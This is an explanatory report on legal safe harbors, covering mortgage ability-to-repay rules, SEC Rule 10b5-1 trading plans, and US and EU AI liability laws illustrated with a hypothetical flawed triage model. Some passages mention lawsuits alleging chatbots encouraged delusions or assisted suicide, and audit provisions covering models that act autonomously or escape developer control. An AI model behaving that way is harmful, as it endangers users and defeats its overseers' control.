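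Lenders can avoid most of this risk by making a "qualified mortgage". Such a loan cannot last more than 30 years, have interest-only payments or let the balance grow, and its fees usually cannot exceed 3% of the loan. Under the original rule, the borrower's monthly debt payments, including the mortgage, also could not exceed 43% of pre-tax income.

A qualified mortgage gives the lender more legal protection if the loan is cheaper. According to the CFPB's *Ability-to-Repay and Qualified Mortgage Rule Assessment Report* (2019), most lenders get a full safe harbor if a first mortgage's annual percentage rate is less than 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark rate for borrowers with good credit. Otherwise, they get only a rebuttable presumption, which the borrower can overturn by showing, for example, that the loan left too little money to live on.

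In this invented example, the borrower earns $10,000 a month, the benchmark rate is 4%, and the loan meets the other conditions.

| Monthly debt payments | Annual percentage rate | Lender's protection under the original rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4,200 | 5% | Safe harbor |
| $4,200 | 6% | Rebuttable presumption |
| $4,400 | 5% | Neither, so the lender must defend its decision on the facts |

The price threshold keeps some case-by-case review for expensive loans, which tend to go to riskier borrowers.

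The 43% limit did not apply to most of the market at first. The CFPB temporarily exempted loans that were eligible for purchase by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The limit mainly affected "jumbo" loans, which are too large for those companies to buy and made up about 5% of the market in 2014. Researchers could therefore compare jumbo loans with smaller ones that were exempt.

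### Lenders avoided loans outside the safe harbor

*Regulating Household Leverage* (DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon, 2019) used records of about 1.2 million fixed-rate loans for home purchases from 2010 to 2015. It compared jumbo loans above and below the 43% limit, before and after the rule took effect, and used the exempt loans to check whether the limit explained the difference.

Interest rates on jumbo loans above the limit rose by 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points relative to rates on jumbo loans below it. On the average jumbo loan of $640,000, that adds roughly $640 to $960 in interest in the first year. The CFPB had predicted an increase of 0.03 to 0.10 points if lenders passed on all their extra costs.

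The effect on the number of loans was larger. DeFusco and colleagues estimated what would have happened in 2014 without the rule by adjusting the 2013 pattern of jumbo loans for changes among exempt loans. Of the jumbo loans that would have been above 43%, about 20% moved to the limit or just below it, as theory predicts, and another 15% were not made. Actual lending at 44% was less than half of lending at 43%.

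Some borrowers seem to have got under the limit by switching to adjustable-rate mortgages, which had lower initial payments. With these loans included, about a third of the high-debt loans moved below the limit and 10% disappeared. Borrowers who switched satisfied the rule but took on the risk that interest rates would rise.

The higher interest rate explains little of the fall in lending. A typical borrower with debts at 45% of income would have had to borrow about 4.4% less to get under the limit, while earlier research suggests that such a small rate increase would normally cut borrowing by less than 0.5%. Most of the fall probably came from lenders refusing to make the loans. Lenders that relied on brokers or other firms to collect borrowers' documents cut these loans the most, perhaps because they could be liable for someone else's poor checks.

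The CFPB found a larger effect at nine big lenders that gave it their application records. It estimated that, from 2014 to 2016, the rule eliminated 63% to 70% of the high-debt home purchase loans outside the safe harbor that these lenders would otherwise have approved. That came to between 9,000 and 12,000 loans, or up to 2% of all home purchase loans they approved. The estimate is not directly comparable with DeFusco and colleagues' figures, which cover more lenders but only one year. Some of the borrowers may have found a loan elsewhere.

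After the rule, these lenders approved a smaller share of high-debt applicants at every level of income and credit score, and the average applicant they rejected had a higher income and a better score than before. The CFPB concluded that the lenders were probably avoiding legal risk rather than people who were unlikely to repay.

Yet by January 2019, no borrower had sued under the rule, according to DeFusco and colleagues. Mortgage lenders changed their behavior without waiting for a court ruling, although doctors' lawyers in Maine had been reluctant to rely on a defense that no court had tested. This difference may be partly because a lender can check a loan's price and the borrower's debts before lending, while a doctor cannot be sure that a guideline will fit the next patient.

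### Loans did not become much safer

The CFPB also looked at how many borrowers fell at least 60 days behind within two years of taking out a loan. Its comparison group was loans that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac had bought, which were all exempt from the 43% limit. Some of the loans outside that group were exempt too, so the comparison probably understates any effect.

| Who held the loan | Debt payments as a share of income | Late payers, 2012–2013 loans | Late payers, 2014–2015 loans |
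| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other lenders and investors | 30–43% | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Other lenders and investors | 44–50% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | 30–43% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac | 44–50% | 0.6% | 1.0% |

If lenders had mainly rejected people who could not afford their loans, the 0.6% rate for high-debt borrowers should have fallen. It did not fall, but without the rule it might have risen, as the rate for exempt loans did. However, loans below the limit improved even more relative to exempt loans, so the limit itself may not explain the difference. Lenders were already very cautious by 2013, which left little room for improvement.

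DeFusco and colleagues applied their estimates to loans from 2005 to 2008 to see what the limit might have done in worse times. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell more than 90 days behind or lost the home within five years. Jumbo loans just above 43% had generally performed no worse than those just below. For loans made in 2007, 24% of which defaulted, extending the limit to the whole market would have reduced the default rate by only about 0.2 percentage points. Even under extreme assumptions about how risky high-debt loans were, the reduction would have been 0.7 points.

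Other parts of the rule probably matter more for safety. The CFPB found that 50% to 60% of the mortgages from 2005 to 2007 that went into foreclosure within two years had features the rule now restricts, such as low initial payments that later jumped, or little proof of income. Lenders had largely stopped making such loans by 2014, so nobody can measure how much the rule reduced them. The rule may do more to stop them from coming back.

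The evidence that the safe harbor changed the amount of lending is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made individual loans safer. Less lending can still have wider benefits. *Why the Ability to Repay Rule Is Vital to Financial Stability* (2020) defends the rule as protection for the financial system. The CFPB cites simulations by the economist Daniel Greenwald in which limits on debt relative to income reduced swings in house prices. Smaller swings would help people who never borrowed near the limit, a benefit that the late-payment figures and default estimates don't measure.

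### The price threshold and the lenders' own rulebooks

Lenders did not cluster loans just below the price threshold of 1.5 percentage points above the benchmark, as they did below the debt limit. The CFPB examined about 60,000 loans from seven lenders and found no increase in loans priced just below the threshold in 2014. Lending above the threshold also held steady across the market.

This is only weak evidence that lenders are nearly as comfortable with a presumption as with a full safe harbor. Since 2009, lenders had already been required to check that borrowers could repay expensive loans, so the new rule added little legal risk for those loans. Over 90% of the loans in the sample were also less than one point above the benchmark, so there were few that lenders could have moved.

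The CFPB was more surprised by the popularity of the exemption for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It had expected their market share to shrink, but their share of ordinary-sized home purchase loans, excluding those with government insurance, rose from 69% in 2013 to 71% in 2017. The exemption attracted lenders partly because its instructions were clearer. The CFPB's own guide to calculating income and debt was 11 pages long, and lenders complained that it was ambiguous. Fannie Mae's guide had 108 pages on the subject and Freddie Mac's had 125, and both companies updated them regularly.

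Relying on these companies also gave them some control over the safe harbor. In July 2017 Fannie Mae changed its software to accept more borrowers whose debts exceeded 45% of income. Such loans grew from 6% of its purchases in June to 19% in December, and Fannie Mae tightened its criteria in March 2018. Both changes affected which loans qualified for protection, although the CFPB had not amended its rule.

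The CFPB removed the 43% limit in its *Qualified Mortgage Definition Under the Truth in Lending Act (Regulation Z)* (2020). Most loans now qualify if their price is less than 2.25 percentage points above the benchmark, though lenders must still consider the borrower's debts. The 1.5-point threshold for the full safe harbor remains. NAHB's *CFPB Seeks to Delay Mandatory Compliance of General QM Rule* (2021), a note from the home builders' trade association, reports the CFPB's view that price is a more flexible measure of whether a borrower can repay. How well price measures this depends on lenders judging risk well, which many failed to do before 2008.

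Compliance with the new definition became mandatory in October 2022, when the exemption for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac loans also ended. The rule may change again. Cooley's *CFPB Seeks Input on Potential Reforms to Mortgage Disclosure Rules, Rescission Rights* describes a March 2026 executive order that directed the CFPB to consider tailoring the requirements, and the agency's 2026 agenda lists a possible revision.

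### Executives who trade under a plan

Before the crisis, Angelo Mozilo ran Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender in the United States. In late 2006 he set up plans to sell his Countrywide shares, and by August 2007 he had sold about $139 million worth. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, alleged that he already knew how risky Countrywide's loans had become. In 2010 he settled this and other claims for $67.5 million without admitting wrongdoing.

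Mozilo's plans relied on Rule 10b5-1, which the SEC adopted in 2000. American law forbids executives to trade while they know important information that the public does not. Executives often have such information, so they may have trouble finding a safe time to sell. The rule gives them an affirmative defense if they trade under a plan they made in good faith before they had inside information. The plan must fix the amounts, prices and dates, set a formula for them, or leave the decisions to someone else who has no inside information.

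The original rule had no waiting period, so an executive who expected bad news could adopt a plan and sell the next day. Executives could also cancel their plans. Suppose an executive plans to sell 10,000 shares a month at the market price, then learns that good results are coming and cancels the next sale. If the price rises from $50 to $60, she is $100,000 better off. The ban on insider trading does not cover the cancellation because canceling is not a trade, and all the sales she did make followed the plan.

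Jagolinzer (2009), in *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade*, found signs of both tactics. Sales under plans tended to come after a company's shares had done well and before they did badly, and executives with plans timed their sales better than colleagues without plans. A substantial share of the plans in a random sample began shortly before bad news, and executives tended to cancel sales plans before results improved. Jagolinzer found that people's common habit of selling after prices rise could not fully explain the pattern.

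More than a decade later, *Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) examined over 20,000 plans and found that some executives were using them to avoid losses. It identified three warning signs: a short wait before the first sale, a plan for only one sale, and a sale before the company announced its results for the quarter in which the executive adopted the plan.

Terren Peizer, the chairman of the health company Ontrak, is an example of the first of these. In August 2021 he learned that Ontrak would probably lose its largest customer. He adopted a trading plan almost immediately and began selling shares on the next trading day. Six days after he adopted the plan, Ontrak announced the loss and its shares fell by more than 44%. In 2024 a jury convicted him of fraud and insider trading in the first US criminal prosecution based entirely on trading plans. His plan didn't protect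 him because he already had inside information when he made it. But prosecutors had to prove what he knew and when, which is hard for thousands of plans.

### How the SEC repaired the rule

The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022, and most of the changes took effect the following February.

| Weakness in the original rule | What changed |
| --- | --- |
| Executives could sell right after adopting a plan | Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days, and longer if the company has not yet reported that quarter's results, up to 120 days. Other employees must wait 30 days |
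| Executives could run several plans and cancel the least profitable | The defense generally does not cover overlapping plans, and covers only one single-sale plan a year |
| Executives could adjust a plan as they learned more | Changing the amount, price or timing of trades counts as adopting a new plan, with a new wait |
| Executives could cancel quietly | Companies must disclose each quarter which directors and officers adopted or ended plans |

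Directors and officers must also certify that they have no inside information when they adopt a plan, and anyone who uses one must act in good faith throughout. These conditions depend on what a person knew or intended, so they are harder to enforce than the waiting period, which depends only on dates. If Peizer had waited 90 days to sell under his August plan, the bad news would have been public for almost three months, and he would have gained nothing from knowing it early.

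Some problems remain. An executive may know something that will stay secret for more than 120 days, such as a weakness in a product due out next year. Executives can still cancel a plan before good news, though they now have to explain why if anyone questions their good faith. The SEC also dropped a proposed 30-day wait for companies that buy back their own shares.

A waiting period would not have fixed the problem with the triage developer's certificate. Like Peizer, the developer met the formal requirements while knowing something they did not capture. But Ontrak was going to have to tell investors about its lost customer, whereas the flaw in the triage model could have stayed secret until a patient sued.

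## What do current AI laws protect, and what do they leave to courts?

The main AI laws in the United States and the European Union protect firms more from regulators than from lawsuits by people the firms injure. Under some of these laws, a firm that follows a recognized process has a stronger position against an attorney general or a market regulator. But an injured person can usually still sue, and the court then judges the firm's conduct on the facts of the case.

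### Colorado's two safe harbors

In May 2024 Colorado became the first US state to pass a broad AI law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It would have required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", unlawful treatment or impact based on traits such as age, race, sex or disability.

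The act also set specific tasks. Developers would have had to tell deployers how they had tested a system and what its known limitations were. Most deployers would have had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and tell people when a system was helping to make a decision about them.

A firm that did all this would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if the attorney general sued. The wording was slightly circular, because the section the firm had to comply with included the duty of care itself. Lawmakers presumably meant to reward firms for doing the specific tasks.

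A firm that had violated the act could raise an affirmative defense. It had to prove that it had found and fixed the violation as a result of feedback it had encouraged, an internal review, or adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. It also had to otherwise comply with a recognized risk framework, for example by following both NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI.

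In the triage case, the model underrated heart attacks in women, which might have counted as algorithmic discrimination unless FDA clearance had exempted the model. The developer knew about the flaw and left it in place, so it would have failed the requirement to fix the problem and lost the defense, even if its paperwork had followed both frameworks perfectly. The developer would also have had to tell the hospital about the flaw as a known limitation.

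Neither protection would have affected the woman's own lawsuit. Both applied only when the attorney general sued under the act, and the act left all other claims and defenses as they were. She could not have sued under the act itself.

### What replaced them

The 2024 act never took effect. Lawmakers tried twice to rewrite it but only postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, reports that the governor formed a working group in October 2025 and that the legislature adopted its proposal almost word for word. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block the original act. The US Justice Department moved to join the suit, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), an update from the privacy group EPIC.

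Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on May 14, 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

| | 2024 act | 2026 act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | None |
| Main tasks | Risk programs, yearly impact assessments, documentation and notices | Documentation, notices, correction of personal data and human review |
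| Protection for firms that did the tasks | Rebuttable presumption of reasonable care | None |
| Protection for firms that broke the rules | Affirmative defense if they found and fixed the problem and followed a framework | Usually 60 days to fix the problem after a notice, until 2030 |
| Who can enforce the act | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Effect of compliance on other claims | None | None, and the act says expressly that compliance is no defense |

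Shook, Hardy & Bacon considers the loss of the defenses less significant than it appears, because the new obligations are clearer. A safe harbor is most useful when a firm cannot tell whether it has met its duty. Under the 2024 act, an employer that used AI to screen job applicants had good reason to want a presumption, because it could not be sure that a court would find its care "reasonable". Under the 2026 act, the employer must send an explanation within 30 days if the system influences a decision to reject someone, and it can check whether it has done so.

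Some of the new terms are still vague. For example, a rejected applicant can ask for "meaningful human review", but only to the extent that it is commercially reasonable. A safe harbor for a particular review procedure might have been useful. The attorney general must write rules on this by January 2027, which could provide some of the same certainty.

The 60-day period to fix violations partly replaces the old affirmative defense, which rewarded firms for finding problems themselves. Under the new act, a firm can instead wait for the attorney general to find a violation and then fix it, unless it violated the act knowingly or repeatedly.

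Discrimination now falls under existing anti-discrimination laws, which people can enforce in court. The 2026 act requires courts to divide fault between the developer and the deployer. Developers are responsible only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to, and neither side can use a contract to pass on liability for its own discrimination. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), another law firm's summary, suggests that this may lead companies to do the testing the legislature no longer requires. EPIC regards the removal of the testing and risk requirements as a loss of important protections.

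Both could be right about different firms. A large employer that expects lawsuits, like firm A in the earlier example, may keep testing. A firm like B, which rarely faces lawsuits from rejected applicants, no longer has a specific duty to look for bias. The new notices could raise its risk somewhat, because applicants will at least learn that an automated system influenced the decision.

The change is worse for the woman in the triage case. Most of the new act does not apply to care decisions made by hospitals covered by HIPAA or by their contractors. The developer would probably have no duty under the act to tell the hospital about the flaw.

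Enforcement may also be light. The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra employee. In October 2026 the department said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a statement does not bind the attorney general, and asked for the policy to be written into the rules.

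The xAI lawsuit adds uncertainty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) quotes a court order that bars the attorney general from enforcing either the original act or its replacement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement was still on hold in early October.

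### Defenses in Texas and Utah

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect in January 2026. It prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or crime, discriminate unlawfully, or cause certain other harms. Only the attorney general can sue, and must first give the firm 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the firm could have fixed to $200,000 for one it could not.

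A firm has a defense if someone else used its system for the prohibited purpose, or if the firm discovered the violation through feedback, testing, or following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review also qualifies if the firm substantially complies with NIST's framework for generative AI or a similar one. Unlike Colorado's old defense, the discovery defense does not itself require the firm to fix the violation. That duty comes from the separate 60-day notice.

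These defenses may not change behavior much, because the prohibitions are narrow. The triage developer knew that its model worked less well for some women, but it did not intend to discriminate against them. Under the Texas act, a worse result for one group is not enough to prove intent. The developer would probably win without these defenses, so it would have little reason to adopt NIST's framework to qualify for one.

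Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots requires more of firms. A chatbot's supplier can raise an affirmative defense to claims under the state's professional licensing rules, such as a claim that the chatbot practiced therapy without a license. The supplier must show that it wrote a detailed safety policy, filed it with the state's consumer protection division, kept records on how it built the chatbot, and was following the policy at the time of the alleged violation.

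The policy must involve licensed therapists in developing and reviewing the chatbot. It must also provide for testing before release and regularly afterward to ensure that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed professional would. This standard is demanding because it covers results as well as process, so a supplier could not meet it just by keeping good records.

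Utah's defense does not appear to cover an ordinary negligence claim by a user the chatbot harmed. The consumer protection division separately enforces the law's privacy and disclosure rules, with fines of up to $2,500 per violation. No firm appears to have used the Texas or Utah defenses in a reported case, so nobody knows how strictly courts will read them.

### Required processes without a shield

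California, New York and Illinois regulate the largest developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Their laws require these developers to follow a process, rather than giving legal protection to firms that adopt one voluntarily.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but allows only 72 hours for reports. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

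Compliance with SB 53 does not protect a developer from civil suits. The act adds to a developer's other legal duties and leaves existing remedies in place. New York's act takes the same approach, and Illinois's audit requirement seems to give developers no legal protection in return. SB 53 contains one narrow safe harbor, which covers only incident reporting. California can accept reports made under a suitable federal law in place of those SB 53 requires.

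These laws could even make lawsuits easier to win, because claimants may be able to use a developer's published framework and incident reports as evidence. Under SB 53, a developer also faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to follow its own framework, which gives it another reason to promise less. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that SB 53 treats as a large developer, the penalty for each violation is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue, so the threat of damages is probably a stronger reason to take care.

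California came closer to a true safe harbor with SB 813, a bill on private AI certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version as giving civil immunity for harm from certified AI. Lawmakers later removed a provision that would have had courts presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

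The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 contains neither protection. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), audits are voluntary, and an audit under the act's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. American courts generally treat compliance that way already, so this provision may not give developers much more reason to pay for an audit. It also applies to any audit under those standards, whatever the auditor found. A jury in the triage case would presumably need to hear what the audit had covered before deciding how much weight to give it.

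The system will take years to set up. A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verification organizations. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a registry of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

California uses both mandatory audits and private lawsuits to regulate chatbots that act as companions to children. SB 1119, which Newsom signed the same month, is the only US law that requires operators of these chatbots to assess risks to children and submit to independent child safety audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, 2026). A child who suffers actual harm from a violation, or a parent on the child's behalf, can sue. The session's other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to public officials (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State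 AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

California's AB 316 also bars a firm that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI acted autonomously, according to *New Laws 2026*. The triage developer could still argue that it took reasonable care or that the model did not cause the injury.

### The European Union's presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use. In Europe, the triage developer would have to meet the act's requirements for such uses, including those on risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. It could gain the act's presumption of conformity with these requirements by following harmonized standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The presumption applies once the Commission has listed the standards in the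 EU's *Official Journal*.

The presumption means that a developer doesn't have to work out its own way to prove that it meets each requirement. For some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, it also saves money, because a developer that has applied the standards in full can assess its own system, while others must use an outside body.

The presumption is weaker than immunity even against regulators, who can rebut it with evidence. Under Article 82 of the act, if a system meets every requirement but still endangers people's health or safety, the national authority must also require the firm to deal with the risk. A European regulator that learned of the flaw in the triage model could therefore demand a fix, even if the model conformed to every standard.

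The presumption has had little practical effect so far because the standards are late. The standards bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the first draft, on quality management, went out for public comment only in October of that year. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay the high-risk requirements, which had been due to take effect that August. The new dates are December 2027 for most uses on the act's high-risk list, and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

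The Commission published a separate code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Developers can rely on it to show that they meet their duties under the act until harmonized standards are available. The code does not create a presumption of conformity, but a regulator can check signatories against familiar commitments, while developers that have not signed must explain their own methods. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

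Developers that sign still face scrutiny. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risks, told Jahangir (2026) in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission began asking companies about their safety practices roughly three weeks later. Requests reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed, and to Meta, which had not.

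### Suing an AI developer in Europe

Neither the standards nor the code gives immunity from civil claims, because both concern a firm's duties to regulators. Claims for injuries fall under national law and the new Product Liability Directive. Under the directive, if the woman in the triage case presented a plausible claim, a court could order the developer to disclose its internal tests, and would presume that the model was defective if the developer refused.

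A court can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the injury, if the technology makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. These rules would help claimants most against developers like firm B, whose victims can rarely prove fault. Developers also remain responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control or from failing to supply an update needed for safety, so a developer could become liable for a model that was safe enough at release if it stopped maintaining it.

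Under the directive, courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement. Because the AI Act's high-risk requirements have been delayed, a patient cannot yet use a breach of them to trigger this presumption, though she may be able to rely on other rules, such as those for medical devices.

The directive also covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, and lost data, so it would not compensate a job applicant whom an AI system unfairly rejected. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring negligence claims over AI by letting courts presume, in some cases, that a firm's breach of a relevant duty of care caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so such claims still depend on each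 country's rules. Several members of the European Parliament have since argued that recent incidents involving AI agents exposed gaps in the law, according to Jahangir's interview with Uuk.

### Investigations and lawsuits in the United States

State officials have sued OpenAI without waiting for AI-specific laws. Eight state attorneys general sued on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reported that the states accuse the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading" protections for different age groups.

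In October the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, and Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. An investigation can therefore affect a developer's choices before any court decides what the law requires, though the developer may make changes more to satisfy the agency than to reduce harm.

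Courts have decided only a few cases about harm from AI. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The sum was small and no one was physically injured, but the tribunal held the airline liable, as the chatbot's deployer, for not taking reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate.

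The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT gave a journalist a false report that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. In 2025, a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI, partly because Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. OpenAI had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them, and the judge was unwilling to treat releasing a model that sometimes makes mistakes as negligent in itself. The ruling is encouraging for developers that can document their precautions, but a trial court's decision does not bind other courts.

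The largest verdict was over a 2019 crash in Florida. A Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had been reaching for his phone with his foot on the accelerator. In 2025 a federal jury put 67% of the blame on the driver and 33% on Tesla, after hearing claims that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had given inadequate warnings. Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The trial judge later upheld the verdict.

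Immunity would have kept the jury from considering Tesla's design choices. The size of the verdict gives other carmakers a strong reason to take care, but the verdict doesn't specify which precautions would have been enough.

Chatbot cases have given developers less guidance. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability and negligence claims against Character.AI proceed. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after forming an intense attachment to one of the company's chatbots. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided whether the design was defective. OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits over alleged harms, but no jury seems to have decided yet what reasonable care requires of a company offering a chatbot to the public.

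## What would proposed AI liability shields give, and who supports them?

Current AI laws mostly leave injured people free to sue. Three American bills proposed limiting those suits for developers that disclosed information or passed an audit, but none appears to have become law with its liability shield intact. The table describes SB 813 as it stood in 2025, when it still offered an affirmative defense.

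| | RISE Act (US Senate) | SB 813 (California, 2025 version) | SB 3444 (Illinois) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the developer must do | Publish documents about the model and tell professionals about its known limitations | Get certified by a private body that the state attorney general has approved | Publish a safety protocol and a transparency report before release |
| Protection | Immunity | Affirmative defense | Immunity |
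| Harms and claimants covered | Errors made while a licensed professional uses the model for a client, whoever sues | Claims for personal injury or property damage | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage |
| What forfeits protection | Recklessness, willful misconduct, or failing to update the documents in time if that causes harm | Intentional misconduct, or losing the certificate | Causing the harm intentionally or recklessly |
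| Status | Referred to the Senate Commerce Committee in June 2025 | Signed in September 2026 without the defense | Filed in February 2026 and in committee that April |

SB 813, a 2025 bill, changed the most. In its successor, lawmakers kept the private auditors but removed the legal protection.

### Disclosure under the RISE Act

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, requires a developer to publish two documents before releasing a model. A "model card" covers the model's training data, testing, limitations and safeguards. A "model specification" sets out the instructions that shape its behavior, including those users never see. The developer may redact trade secrets unrelated to safety if it justifies each redaction. It must also give professionals clear documentation of the model's known limitations and failure modes.

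In return, the developer gets immunity for mistakes it might have prevented. The act defines an error partly as output that is false, misleading or incomplete in a way a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. Negligence claims also depend on foreseeable harm, so the immunity would cover much of what an injured client would otherwise sue over.

In the triage case, the developer would lose its immunity if it hid the flaw, because it had to document known failure modes. The act would work better here than the verifier's checklist did. But a developer that disclosed the flaw could probably release the model unchanged and keep its immunity, unless a court considered that reckless, so the $300,000 fix would save it nothing in damages.

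Disclosure might still prevent injuries, because some hospitals would refuse to buy a model with a documented weakness. If each hospital paid $50,000 a year, losing six for a year would cost the developer as much as the fix. This pressure depends on hospitals reading the documentation and having a better model to buy. Where they have no alternative, the act would leave doctors and nurses to work around the flaw.

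The act might not cover the triage model. It applies to professionals who exercise independent judgment when they use a tool, so the developer would have a better claim to immunity if a nurse reviewed each ranking than if the model sorted patients automatically.

If the developer discovered the flaw only after release, it would have 30 days to update its documents. If it missed that deadline, it would lose immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. On the earlier numbers, the model would handle about 41,000 patients in those 30 days, with a 15% chance that the flaw would seriously delay at least one of them. The developer would keep its immunity against that patient unless it had been reckless. It could also meet the deadline without changing the model, because the duty applies only to the documents.

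The model card has to be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers, so if every developer published a thin card, that might be enough. In a negligence case, a court could still find the whole industry's practice inadequate, as in *The T.J. Hooper*.

### Certification under SB 813

Under the 2025 version of SB 813, a developer would have had to satisfy an outside certifier before getting any liability protection. According to the law firm Pillsbury, certifiers would have had to be independent of the industry, audit developers' risk protocols and decertify systems that fell short. Certifiers would have competed for developers' business, which might have made them less strict, but even a lenient audit is a harder test than publishing a document.

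However, the audits did not have to cover the same harms as the defense. Certifiers had to have plans for high-impact risks such as cyberattacks, biological and nuclear weapons, manipulation, and models that act autonomously or escape the developer's control, but the defense applied to claims for any personal injury or property damage. The developer of a triage model might have earned its certificate largely by showing that the model would not help anyone build a weapon, then used that certificate to defend against a claim by a woman whose heart attack the model had missed. A good certifier could also have checked for missed heart attacks, but none of the listed risks would have given it a reason to.

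Intentional misconduct is the only conduct Pillsbury mentions that would defeat the defense. The triage developer did not intend to hurt anyone, so it could have kept the defense even if a court thought it had been reckless. Under the RISE Act, it would have lost its immunity if it had been reckless.

### Publication under SB 3444

SB 3444 would not help the triage developer because it covers only catastrophes. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human involvement in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The bill protects developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or at a computing cost above $100 million.

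According to the Illinois General Assembly's official summary, *AI Model Safety* (2026), protection under the bill depends on publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that the protocol includes how the developer tests for catastrophic risks, what level of risk will make it act, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it monitors models after release. The transparency report must summarize the results of the developer's safety assessments.

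But the bill does not require those results to be good or independently audited. A developer that ignored its own protocol might struggle to deny that it was reckless, but one that carefully followed a weak protocol would probably keep its immunity.

Developers could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or by agreeing with a US federal agency to let it evaluate their models. The federal route comes closest to a real test because experts outside the company could examine the model, but agreeing to the evaluation would be enough to qualify, whatever the agency found.

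Many developers could get this immunity without doing anything new, in which case it would not encourage them to take extra care. SB 3444 would accept compliance with a substantially similar framework in another state, which might include California's SB 53. Having signed the EU's code of practice might also be enough.

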